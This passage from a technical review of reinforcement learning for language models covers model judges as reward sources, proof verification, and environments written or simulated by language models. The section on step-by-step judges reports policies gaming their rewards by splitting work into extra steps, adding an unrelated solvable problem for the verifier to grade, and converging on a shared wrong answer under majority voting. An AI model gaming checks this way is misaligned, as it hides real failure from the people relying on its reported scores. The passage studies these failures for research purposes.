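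### When the trained policy improves

Rahman and colleagues used their verifiers to provide the reward in RL. The policy was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they first trained to write solutions in marked steps. They also ran RL with a standard reward rule that compares the final answer with the answer key. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, first for a single attempt at each problem and then averaged over 16 attempts.

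| Reward | Verifier's F1 | One attempt | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | n/a | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Answer key | n/a | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Model that marks steps | 67.5 | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Model that explains and marks steps | 65.7 | 47.4% | 45.2% |

Training with the explaining verifier produced a better policy than training with the answer key, possibly because an answer key rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, while a model can reject it. A control run with random rewards produced no improvement, which makes it less likely that any reward at all would have helped this Qwen model. But solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, and the advantage might not carry over to long rollouts.

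The verifier with the higher F1 on ProcessBench trained the worse policy. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first error in each of a fixed set of solutions, whereas in RL it must correctly rank the policy's own solutions as they change. The experiment also doesn't show that voting on the labels improved the policy, because both verifiers used in RL were trained on voted labels. An RL run with a verifier trained on single checks would have tested the effect of voting directly.

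Model-based and rule-based rewards can also be combined. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, an eight-billion-parameter policy received the usual reward for a correct answer and a smaller one based on how the judge ranked its reasoning. Like the ranking model in Xiaomi's run, the extra reward can distinguish rollouts that the rule scores equally. The policy reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps, averaged over three runs. In a robotics task, where a judge scored progress throughout each attempt, the policy needed about 1.8 times fewer steps, and its final success rate was 0.76 instead of 0.69.

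Partial credit may help most when complete success is rare. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each image request into sub-questions and scored each image by the share it satisfied. Suppose there are two sub-questions, and 40% of images satisfy neither, 40% satisfy one and 20% satisfy both. An all-or-nothing reward would correctly rank only half of the pairs that differ in quality, because it treats the first two kinds of image alike. A graded reward would rank every pair correctly if the verifier made no mistakes. Their trained graded verifier was only slightly more accurate than the best binary one (0.684 compared with 0.672), but they report that it worked significantly better as a reward for image generation.

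#### How accurate a rubric judge needs to be

Plesner and colleagues tested the link between verifier accuracy and policy performance more broadly. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rewards from judges chosen from a set of 12 models. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained policies. They also measured how closely each training judge agreed with these three models on a fixed set of answers.

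Training with a very inaccurate judge could lower a policy's score. The smallest policy ended well below its starting score when the judge was LFM2 24B, whose F1 was only 0.54 on the hard medical questions. Above that level, a judge's F1 poorly predicted how well the policy would score after training. Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, but the largest policy reached a score of 0.34 with either judge. When the judge was that policy's original model, which also had an F1 of about 0.76, the policy ended below its starting score.

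This may be partly because F1 treats every criterion equally, while the reward weights them. GRPO also compares rollouts within a group, so a judge that is too strict with all of them may do little damage. Testing on fixed answers can't reveal which new mistakes by the judge a policy will learn to exploit.

Across the three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge achieved 95% of the improvement available from the best judge in each setting. Grading with it cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the three reference judges. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, so this may overstate how well a developer could choose a judge in advance. They did not train a policy with the reference judges, which could have produced a larger improvement. Language models also assigned the final scores, so a policy could have scored higher by learning preferences that its training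 judge shared with those models.

There is less evidence on agentic tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used the same training pipeline on two sets of tasks, and a language model scored one of the sets. The reward rose steadily from 0.54 to 0.73 in the run scored by the language model, while in the other run it rose from 0.47 to 0.51 and then collapsed to 0.14. Yet GPT-5 preferred the trained agent to the original in 25 of 30 comparisons for the run that collapsed, and in 22 of 30 for the run that rose steadily. The runs differed in their tasks as well as their scoring, so they don't isolate the effect of the verifier, but they do show that a smooth reward curve can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy.

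### How policies exploited step-by-step judges

More detailed feedback gave Rahman and colleagues' policies more to exploit. In one experiment, they rewarded a combination of the final verdict and the share of steps that the verifier marked correct:

reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps)

A reward that scores a solution by its fraction of correct steps gives 18/19 when one step out of 19 is wrong. Splitting the same work into 39 steps, still with only one wrong, raises the score to 38/39. The policy learned to split steps this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, dividing simple additions into several parts. Of the four reward types tested, this one produced the worst policy.

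A formula that divided each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect. The policy put its entire solution into a single step, because one correct step was then enough to earn the full step reward.

The most successful formula applied the rollout's advantage only to steps whose marks agreed with it, so a correct step in a failed solution received no penalty. This reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the reward depended only on the final verdict. But it too encouraged long solutions unless the researchers penalised extra steps, and the verifier missed more errors as solutions grew longer.

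Without strict format rules, policies learned to exploit even the final verdict by adding a second, unrelated problem that they could solve. The verifier judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tasks fell nearly to zero. With the step-marking verifiers, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. A simple program prevented this by allowing only one answer with nothing after it, whereas more votes from the verifier might not have caught the error.

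A policy can learn to exploit majority voting when the vote determines its reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded solutions for agreeing with the majority of 16 attempts, progress at first matched that of training with the answer key. After about 150 steps, performance collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In ScalePRM, the votes were collected before RL, so the policy couldn't influence them.

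### Verifying proofs without an answer key

Mathematical proofs are harder for models to verify, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid reasoning and may have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs, using another model's judgement as the reward.

They began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used RL to train a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and predicts its score. An analysis in the right format earned

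1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A verifier could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while reporting an error that doesn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Its training data came from analyses rated by mathematicians. They then multiplied the main verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

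With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, so they partly measure how well the verifier learned to get high ratings from it.

#### Training the prover to judge itself

The proof writer initially tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. If the format is right, the reward is

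0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high if the model predicts the verifier's score accurately and the meta-verifier approves of its reasoning. A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it as worthless can earn up to 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect earns nothing. For a proof that deserves 0.5, an accurate rating can bring the total to 0.62, and a perfect rating can bring it to at most 0.50. This rewards the model for finding errors, and rewards it most for fixing them before it finishes.

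#### Using more checks to label hard proofs

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. DeepSeek replaced the mathematicians' labels with extra inference:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes several checks, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
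3. If enough analyses that give the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

Repeating the analysis helps because a single one may miss a subtle error. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the error, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an error in a sound proof, 16 analyses will produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time. The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms, and checking a reported error is easier than finding one. As with other forms of voting, an error that the verifier always misses will remain.

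In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks. Each round trained the verifier first, used it as the starting point for the prover, and then combined proving and verifying abilities in the next verifier. Unlike a fixed judge in ordinary RL, the verifier keeps learning from the kinds of proof that the current policy writes.

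The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs. These results also relied on a great deal of inference at test time. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof (4,096 analyses in all), then went through up to 16 rounds of revision.

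This is strong evidence that RL can work with a model-based verifier in a field where no simple rule can judge the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much verification to use, because the competition scores reflect both better training and extensive search, and DeepSeek did not compare them with the scores of a model trained using fewer checks.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

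No published study seems to have divided a fixed RL budget between rollouts and verification to find the best balance. Khatri and colleagues left this question to future work. The closest experiment, *DUET* (2026), divides a token budget between the choice of problems and the length of rollouts. When training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, DUET did better than ordinary GRPO with half as many tokens. Allocation can therefore matter a great deal, but DUET didn't vary the amount of compute used for verification.

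Kwok and colleagues' mathematics result gives a rough break-even point. If a judge reduces the number of training steps by about 10%, it saves compute only if it adds less than roughly 11% to the compute used in each step. Their method for choosing among finished rollouts would probably exceed that. It compares every rollout with a few leading ones, using three criteria and eight repeats. With 16 rollouts and three leaders, this takes 58 comparisons and 1,392 evaluations, each of which reads two rollouts. A lighter version could stay below the limit, particularly if the rollouts are long and the judge is small.

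The best balance should also change during training. Requiring three independent approvals saved many rollouts in the earlier example with a 1% success rate, but at 50% it would increase the number needed from about 1.2 times the ideal to about 1.3 times, because it rejects more correct answers. A developer might therefore use several checks on the hardest tasks and a single check on the rest.

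## Experiments with training environments written by language models

Developers can use inference compute to create new tasks as well as to judge attempts at existing ones. A language model can write a program that behaves like a shop or a music service, fill it with data, invent requests for an agent to carry out, and write code that checks the result. The finished environment runs as ordinary software, unlike a simulation in which a model generates every response, so the model only has to write it once and the developer can reuse it for thousands of rollouts.

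### One environment from start to finish

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a pipeline called Agent World Model, which they used to produce 1,000 environments. GPT-5 does the writing, in five stages:

1. **Scenario.** Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model describes new sites and apps. A filter keeps those whose users mainly create, read, change and delete records, and removes near-duplicates.
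2. **Tasks.** For each scenario, the model invents ten requests. An agent must be able to complete them through tools alone, with the user already logged in.
3. **Database.** The model designs the tables that the tasks require and fills them with sample records.
4. **Tools.** It specifies the operations an agent can use, then writes the program that carries them out.
5. **Checking code.** For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

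One scenario is a simplified Spotify. An invented task asks the agent to find "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes", so the database must contain the song, the artist and a playlist with that name belonging to the user. The finished environment has 45 tools and about 2,400 lines of code. An agent lists the tools, searches for the song, looks up the playlist and adds the song to it. The checking code then finds the playlist in both copies of the database, lists its songs in each, and reports whether "Blinding Lights" has been added.

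GPT-5 sets the reward after reading the code's report and the rollout. It gives 1 if the agent completed the task, 0.1 if it completed part of it and 0 if it failed. A badly formed tool call ends the rollout at once with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues give examples of why they use both the code and GPT-5. In one rollout, the agent's request succeeded even though the database looked the same before and after, so code alone would have recorded a failure. In another, the agent accidentally created a duplicate event and added a session to it. The rollout looked successful, but the database showed that the real event hadn't changed.

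When a component fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the model for correction, up to five times. More than 85% of components worked on the first attempt. The whole process cost $57.09 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents per environment if each sample is one environment. Specifying the tools was the most expensive stage, at over 40% of the total.

### Making sure a task has a solution

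Agent World Model generates tasks first and then builds environments to support them, but the pipeline never checks an environment by solving a task in it. Its automatic tests mostly establish that the software runs, and a program can start up and answer requests while lacking a record that some task needs. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, it found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and judged that they blocked 11.5% of the tasks.

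Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoForge*, reverse the order and write the final version of the task last. Their pipeline starts from descriptions of tools. A model uses these to design a database and write the code for each tool. The pipeline then links tools when the output of one could be the input of another, and follows random paths along the links. A path might look up a customer by name, list the customer's orders and cancel the latest one. To make the paths harder, the model merges them and adds reasoning steps, such as totalling some prices. It fills the database, drafts a request, runs the sequence of tools, and uses the result to refine the request. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it leaves the database in the same final state as that sequence did, and 0 otherwise.

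Running the sequence proves that at least one route to the required state exists, but not that the request contains enough information to find it. If the request has two reasonable interpretations, the exact comparison will reject one of them.

In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) start with a blueprint of the solution, which lists the facts an agent needs, where to find them, and what a correct answer must contain. The pipeline then builds the data around the blueprint and adds distractors. In one example, a manager asks whether Asia-Pacific suppliers are "hitting the mark this quarter". The answer requires a delivery log and a policy table. The log has 96 relevant deliveries, but the tool shows only 50 rows at a time. The policy table also contains a plausible target of 85% that applies to a different measure. The pipeline finds the correct answer by running the solution on the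 finished data. In this example, 78 of the 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, which is below the real target of 90%. The pipeline also checks for other equally defensible answers.

DeepSeek combined both ideas for V3.2. According to its report, an agent first gathered data and wrote tools, then proposed a simple task with a solution and a checker. The solution could use only the tools, and the agent revised its work until the solution passed. It then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. This filter takes a lot of compute and discards sound tasks that the model can't yet do, though the model would have learned nothing from them at that stage.

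### Filtering and repair

A reference solution can also help test the checker. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite existing command-line tasks, changing the instructions, files, solution, tests and software setup together. They accept a new task only if its solution passes its tests. This catches tests that reject a correct solution, but misses tests that accept everything. To catch those, a developer would also have to run some wrong solutions and make sure they fail.

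*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles that need no tools or database. Each environment is a program that produces any number of puzzles at five levels of difficulty and checks the answers. In one, the solver has to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and the program computes the right answer with a standard algorithm. A language model first judges the code and the wording of the questions, and anything that fails can be revised once. The same model then tries to solve the puzzles, and the researchers keep an environment only if success falls significantly as the difficulty setting rises. This removes environments whose puzzles the model always solves or always fails, and those whose difficulty setting has no effect.

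The third approach is to repair faulty environments instead of discarding them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites for shopping, banking and other purposes. Programs looked for broken links and invalid data, while language models looked for contradictions between pages and for tasks with missing steps. The system repaired the most important faults first, then checked again. Most of the improvement came within three rounds.

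The table gives the yields and costs that these papers report.

| Source | What survived | Cost of building |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | over 85% of components worked first time | about $57 per 100 samples |
| Noronha and colleagues | 80% to 92% of tasks, after repair | $2 to $8 per task |
| Cai and colleagues | not reported | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 environments from 291 attempts | 28,811 tokens per accepted environment |
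| He and colleagues | 418 of about 800 environments | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 94.8% of tasks feasible, after repair | 18 minutes per environment |

These rows aren't directly comparable, since an environment may hold one task or ten and each team set its own standard. Noronha and colleagues also used Agent World Model to generate 300 tasks for their own tools, and kept 217 (72%) after people reviewed them. That yield is lower than the success rates of the individual components suggest.

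Writing an environment with a language model takes little money or compute by any of these measures. Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert would charge $500 to $1,000 for a comparable task. One of Xiaomi's agentic rollouts used at least 110,000 tokens, about four times as many as Wu and colleagues needed for an accepted environment. A further fall in the price of inference would therefore save little on writing environments but more on testing them. Eight attempts at a task that takes 100,000 tokens per attempt use 800,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's filter allowed up to 100 attempts.

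### Whether more environments help

The best-known result on the number of environments comes from *RLVE*, which used 400 of them and found that adding environments consistently improved reasoning. This supports the case for variety, but people designed the environments by hand, so the result doesn't show that a model could have written them.

*RESYN* comes closer to testing this. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 puzzles from its 418 generated environments. The table compares the model before and after this training on two sets of reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard and its harder successor) and two sets of mathematics problems.

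| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The paper also reports that spreading the same total number of puzzles over more environments substantially improved the results. This is the right control because it separates the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data.

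Checking answers with code also helped. Training with the generated checkers improved performance on BIG-Bench Hard by 14% in relative terms, compared with 4% when the researchers relied on a model's own solutions and used no code. A model that can't reliably find the shortest path by reasoning in text can still write a program that does. If the code is correct, a policy can therefore learn from generated environments to solve problems that the model that wrote them would get wrong.

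The gains may be smaller elsewhere, for three reasons. The researchers found some of the topics by showing a model one problem from each part of BIG-Bench Hard, so that test isn't entirely independent, although they passed on only keywords of one or two words. When the untrained model saw three worked examples first, it came within about five points of the trained model working without any, so roughly half of the nine-point gain may reflect better use of abilities it already had. The model also belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, which Schulman avoided for his experiments because of its pre-training data.

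For agentic tasks, Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 and 526 environments. With 10, its scores fell well below those of the untrained model. They improved substantially with 100 and further with 526. Each environment has at most ten tasks, so the number of tasks grew as well, and the improvement could come from either or both.

AutoForge got large gains with only 10 environments, which seems to contradict this. But those environments had 1,078 tasks, whereas ten from Agent World Model have at most 100 in total. AutoForge also used a larger model, started with supervised training on successful rollouts, and tested the model mainly on work similar to the training tasks. A few environments with many tasks may be enough to teach a model one type of job, but broader ability probably needs more variety.

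### Whether better environments help

Zhang and colleagues tested the quality of generated environments most directly. Before any checks, an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks on their generated websites. Simple programmatic checks raised this to 53.2%, a single pass by a language model to 70.4%, and a vote among five model reviews to 79.6%. Their own method reached 94.8%. It took 18 minutes per website, about half as long as the vote, because each check targeted a specific kind of fault. As with the judges of office work, the design of the check mattered more than the amount of inference.

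They then trained the same small agent on different versions of the websites. With the full method, it succeeded at 58.7% of tasks on websites it hadn't seen. When they removed only the check that tasks are feasible, the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6% and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%. Rewarding partial progress mattered nearly as much as this check. When the agent was rewarded only for finishing a task, its success rate was 42.6%.

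However, the agent was not a language model. It had fewer than ten million parameters and learned to choose among the buttons and fields on a page. Impossible tasks might do less harm to a language model trained with GRPO, because groups in which every rollout fails waste compute but don't push the policy toward wrong actions, though checkers that reward the wrong action would still do so.

Faulty environments can also make a set of tasks look harder than it is. In one of AutoGym's batches, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.3 on 57% of the 350 tasks. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and it scored that low on only 39% of them. The number of these hard tasks fell from about 200 to about 110, so nearly half of the apparent difficulty came from faults in the environment, the answer or the checker.

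Bugs in the environments make some claims about difficulty hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues argue that their training tasks are challenging because their models never solved 24% to 28% of them. But if bugs make 12% to 14% of the tasks unsolvable, they could account for about half of those failures.

### Whether targeting the policy's weaknesses helps

The value of a task also depends on how often the current policy succeeds at it. Noronha and colleagues found that 90% of the tasks they made with Agent World Model were easy for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning its average score was at least 0.8. These tasks would be nearly useless for training Opus, though a much smaller policy could still learn from them.

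Harder tasks aren't necessarily more useful for training. AutoGym has settings for how many steps a task needs, how vague the request is and how many distractors it includes. Raising them increased the share of tasks that were hard for Opus from 10% to 39%, but reduced the share of medium tasks from 34.7% to 10%. GRPO might therefore have worked better on the easier batch, which had more medium tasks. Noronha and colleagues didn't train on either batch, but they did train an eight-billion-parameter model on 600 other tasks, chosen to address failures in following instructions. Its reward rose over 500 training steps. They report no test on held-out tasks, so the rise could reflect learning specific to those 600.

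Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of targeting more carefully. Their system first estimates how often the policy solves each original task, then chooses whether to make it harder, easier or merely different. It assumes that a harder version will lower the success rate by 25 percentage points and an easier one will raise it by 25, with smaller changes if the new version moves to a neighbouring skill. It then scores each option by how close the predicted success rate p is to one half:

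score = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 0.08)

For a task that the policy solves 80% of the time, a harder version using the same skill has a predicted solve rate of 55% and scores 0.97. A variation of equal difficulty stays at 80% and scores 0.32, so the system makes the task harder.

They compared this with three fixed instructions for rewriting tasks, each of which produced 100 accepted environments. They trained Qwen 3.5 35B on each set of environments and tested it on two versions of Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software repairs.

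| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Close variations | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| New related tasks | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Fixed ways of evolving tasks | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Targeted rewriting | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Targeted rewriting scored highest on every test, but the best fixed method achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the same gain, so most of the improvement came from training on 100 working tasks of any kind. Targeting added 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the added 2.1 points amount to about two of the 89 tasks. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to rule out chance, although the consistent ranking is some evidence against it.

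The paper doesn't show that the rewritten tasks ended up near a 50% success rate. It also doesn't include a training run on the 100 original tasks. A developer who has those tasks could train on them directly, so without that comparison it's unclear how much the rewriting added.

### Whether the gains carry over to different tasks

If generated environments teach general skills, training in them should improve a policy on tasks they weren't based on. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of their environments and tested them on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 mainly tests whether a model calls the right functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The table shows each score before and after training.

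| Model size | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| 8 billion | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

Every score rose, which is good evidence that some of the learning transfers, but the size of the gain depends on the kind of task. On BFCLv3, the eight-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on problems that need few tool calls but by only 1.1 points on those that need many. On MCP-Universe, the four-billion-parameter model's gain amounts to one extra task. The researchers also adapted all three benchmarks to the tool-calling format they had used in training, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that format.

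The smallest model's gains also depended on limiting the history it saw during training. Wang and colleagues showed the policy only the start of the rollout and its three latest turns, as many agent systems do in use. When they trained this model with the full history instead, it scored 55.4, 15.9 and 6.2 on the three benchmarks, almost the same as before training. They did not try the limited history with other training tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gain limiting the history would produce by itself.

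The verifier also had a large effect. The eight-billion-parameter model reached 60.0 on BFCLv3 with rewards from the checking code alone, 55.5 with a judge that saw only the rollout, and 65.9 with the two combined. At up to 1,024 rollouts per training step, the judge cost about $1.80 per step, or roughly $170 over the full 96 steps. Writing the 526 environments cost about $300, by the estimate above.

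Cai and colleagues report larger gains with a Qwen3 model that has 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active. Its τ²-bench score rose from 58.8% to 74.8% on retail tasks, from 58% to 62% on airline tasks and from 26.3% to 76.3% on telecom tasks. They consider this benchmark similar to their training tasks. For a less similar test, they used the Chinese version of ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools and a different format, after training only in English. Supervised training on successful rollouts improved the score and RL improved it further, so RL contributed something beyond imitation.

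The telecoms score also shows how much a benchmark result can depend on which model plays the simulated customer. The same trained model scored 76.3% with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 90.4% with GPT-5, because GPT-4.1 made mistakes that left some tasks impossible. During training, the reward was more stable when the researchers excluded rollouts that had failed because of the simulated customer, and it declined late in training when they didn't.

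DeepSeek's experiment with V3.2 isolates the effect of synthetic tasks better than most. Starting from the model as it was after supervised training, the developers ran RL on the generated agent tasks alone, with long reasoning turned off. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and a third tool-use benchmark. An earlier model whose RL used only search and coding environments showed no such improvement. This suggests that the content of the generated tasks mattered, and that RL on agentic work in general would not have been enough. The two models had different training histories, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Outsiders can't repeat it because, as Wang and colleagues note, DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments.

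None of these studies compares generated tasks with human-written ones at equal cost. He and colleagues come closest, comparing their model with one trained on a smaller collection of hand-designed puzzles. Their model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, against 66.5% for the other. But they took the 66.5% from the earlier paper, and they had found that its scoring missed some correct answers from the untrained model and so understated that model's score. The same fault may have lowered the 66.5%.

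### Replaying attempts and copying software

Dwarkesh Patel argues that RL works well only in domains where the same task can be replayed many times. GRPO, for example, compares rollouts within a group, which is fair only if they all start from the same situation. A coding agent can restart from the same copy of a repository as often as needed, but a sales agent can't repeat a first call to a customer.

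Generated software meets this condition easily. Wang and colleagues give each of the 1,024 rollouts in a step its own copy of the database and restore the original afterwards. Such environments also run quickly. In Cai and colleagues' system, the language models took about six times as long as the environment did.

Patel also says that building copies of common software remains laborious. The environments from Agent World Model cost 57 cents each, but they copy only part of the original software. The simplified Spotify, for example, has playlists and a listening history but no music, and it doesn't require users to log in. The pipeline excludes news sites, search engines and AI assistants because a database of invented records can't replace their content. It also excludes tasks that depend on clicking through pages. AutoGym's tools resembled a specific product more closely, but when a language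 model rated its main set of tasks on seven qualities, interface realism scored lowest, at 78 out of 100.

A rough copy may still be enough to teach the general skill of using tools, as the results on outside benchmarks suggest. It's less likely to teach an agent the details of a particular program, such as where a setting is or what happens when two people edit the same file. The results on MCP-Universe, the hardest test here, also suggest this. Agents have to deal with real services in that test, and the best of Wang and colleagues' trained models failed nearly 88% of the tasks.

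## Experiments in which a language model plays the environment

A search engine or a customer is hard to reproduce with a database and a set of functions, but a language model can simulate either one. It takes the policy's action as input and generates the response, such as a web page, a tool's output or the customer's next message. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these simulators as one kind of "text world model", a term that also covers environments written as code.

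### One exchange

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, describes simulators for seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phones and search engines. One prompt for the command-line simulator describes a computer, lists its software and sets a condition: only 2 GB of disk space is free. An exchange based on this prompt would go as follows:

1. The policy sends a command to install PyTorch, a large software package.
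2. The simulator reads the description of the computer, the earlier commands and outputs, and the new command.
3. It reasons that the download would finish but that unpacking the files would fill the disk.
4. It writes what a real terminal would show: a progress bar that reaches 100%, then an error about lack of space.
5. The policy asks how full the disk is, and the simulator has to reply that it is full.

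The download and the full disk exist only in the text of the exchange, so the simulator has to keep every later reply consistent with them. In some systems the simulator also decides whether the policy has succeeded.

### When simulation is cheaper than code

Unlike code, a simulator needs inference at every step of every rollout. Let W be the cost of writing the code, e the cost of running it for one step, and s the cost of simulating one step. For N rollouts of K steps each:

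cost with code = W + N × K × e

cost with simulation = N × K × s

If s is larger than e, code takes less compute than simulation once N × K exceeds W / (s − e). Suppose the code takes 28,811 tokens to write, as in Wu and colleagues' pipeline, a simulator writes 500 tokens per step, including its reasoning, and running the code takes almost no compute. Code then takes less compute after 58 steps, or about three 20-step rollouts. Simulating a group of 16 such rollouts would take 160,000 tokens, over five times as many as writing the code.

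Cheaper inference doesn't change this comparison much, because it lowers W and s together. It matters more when the real environment is expensive to run. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that write machine-learning programs. Each program needs its own sandbox and GPU time, whereas a language model can predict the results of many programs in one batch. If e is larger than s, simulation is cheaper for any number of rollouts.

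*Qwen-AgentWorld* recommends simulation mainly for software that a developer can't copy, actions that can't be undone, and rare conditions such as a nearly full disk, rather than as a way to reduce costs.

### DreamGym

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called DreamGym from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on recorded interactions with real environments, adding a written explanation of why each action led to the next state. During RL, the simulator receives the task, the history and a few similar past interactions. It reasons, then writes the next state and a reward, which is 1 only when the policy completes the task. To save tokens, it describes a web page as a short list of elements instead of full code. It also generates variations of tasks that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

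The researchers trained three policies with three to eight billion parameters and tested them in the original environments: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebArena-Lite (realistic websites). The baselines were imitation of recorded attempts, RL in the real environment, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows the average success rate of the three policies.

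| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| DPO | 40,000 | 33.9% | 62.8% | 5.0% |
| GRPO, real | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| GRPO, simulated | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| GRPO, simulated then real | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |
| PPO, real | 80,000 | 64.1% | 67.0% | 6.3% |
| PPO, simulated | 0 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 11.8% |
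| PPO, simulated then real | 5,000 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 12.7% |

Policies trained only in simulation came within three points of those trained in the real environment on WebShop and fell between five and six points short on ALFWorld. After 5,000 steps in the real environment, they matched or beat the policies trained only there on average, with a sixteenth as much real interaction. On WebArena-Lite, training in simulation nearly doubled the success rate of real training, but real training is a weak baseline there because the websites are slow and hard to reset. DreamGym's success rate on this benchmark is above 30% in the paper's text but 9.1% to 14.5% in its results table.

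The zeros in the table cover only interaction during RL. The simulator had already learned from real recordings, though it needed fairly few. With 10,000 recorded steps, it could train a policy to score over 50% on WebShop. Without DreamGym's invented tasks, one policy's WebShop score fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. Removing the simulator's reasoning lowered the score further, to 55.8%, which is good evidence that extra inference at each simulated step can produce a better policy.

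### Lost state and invented facts

A simulator can write a convincing reply while getting the state of the environment wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven large models the full state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, the models almost always got the state right. When it changed something, they got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time, and reasoning first raised this only to 19% to 25%. In a larger test, accuracy was 53% to 81% for calls that changed one thing and 1% to 6% for calls that changed five.

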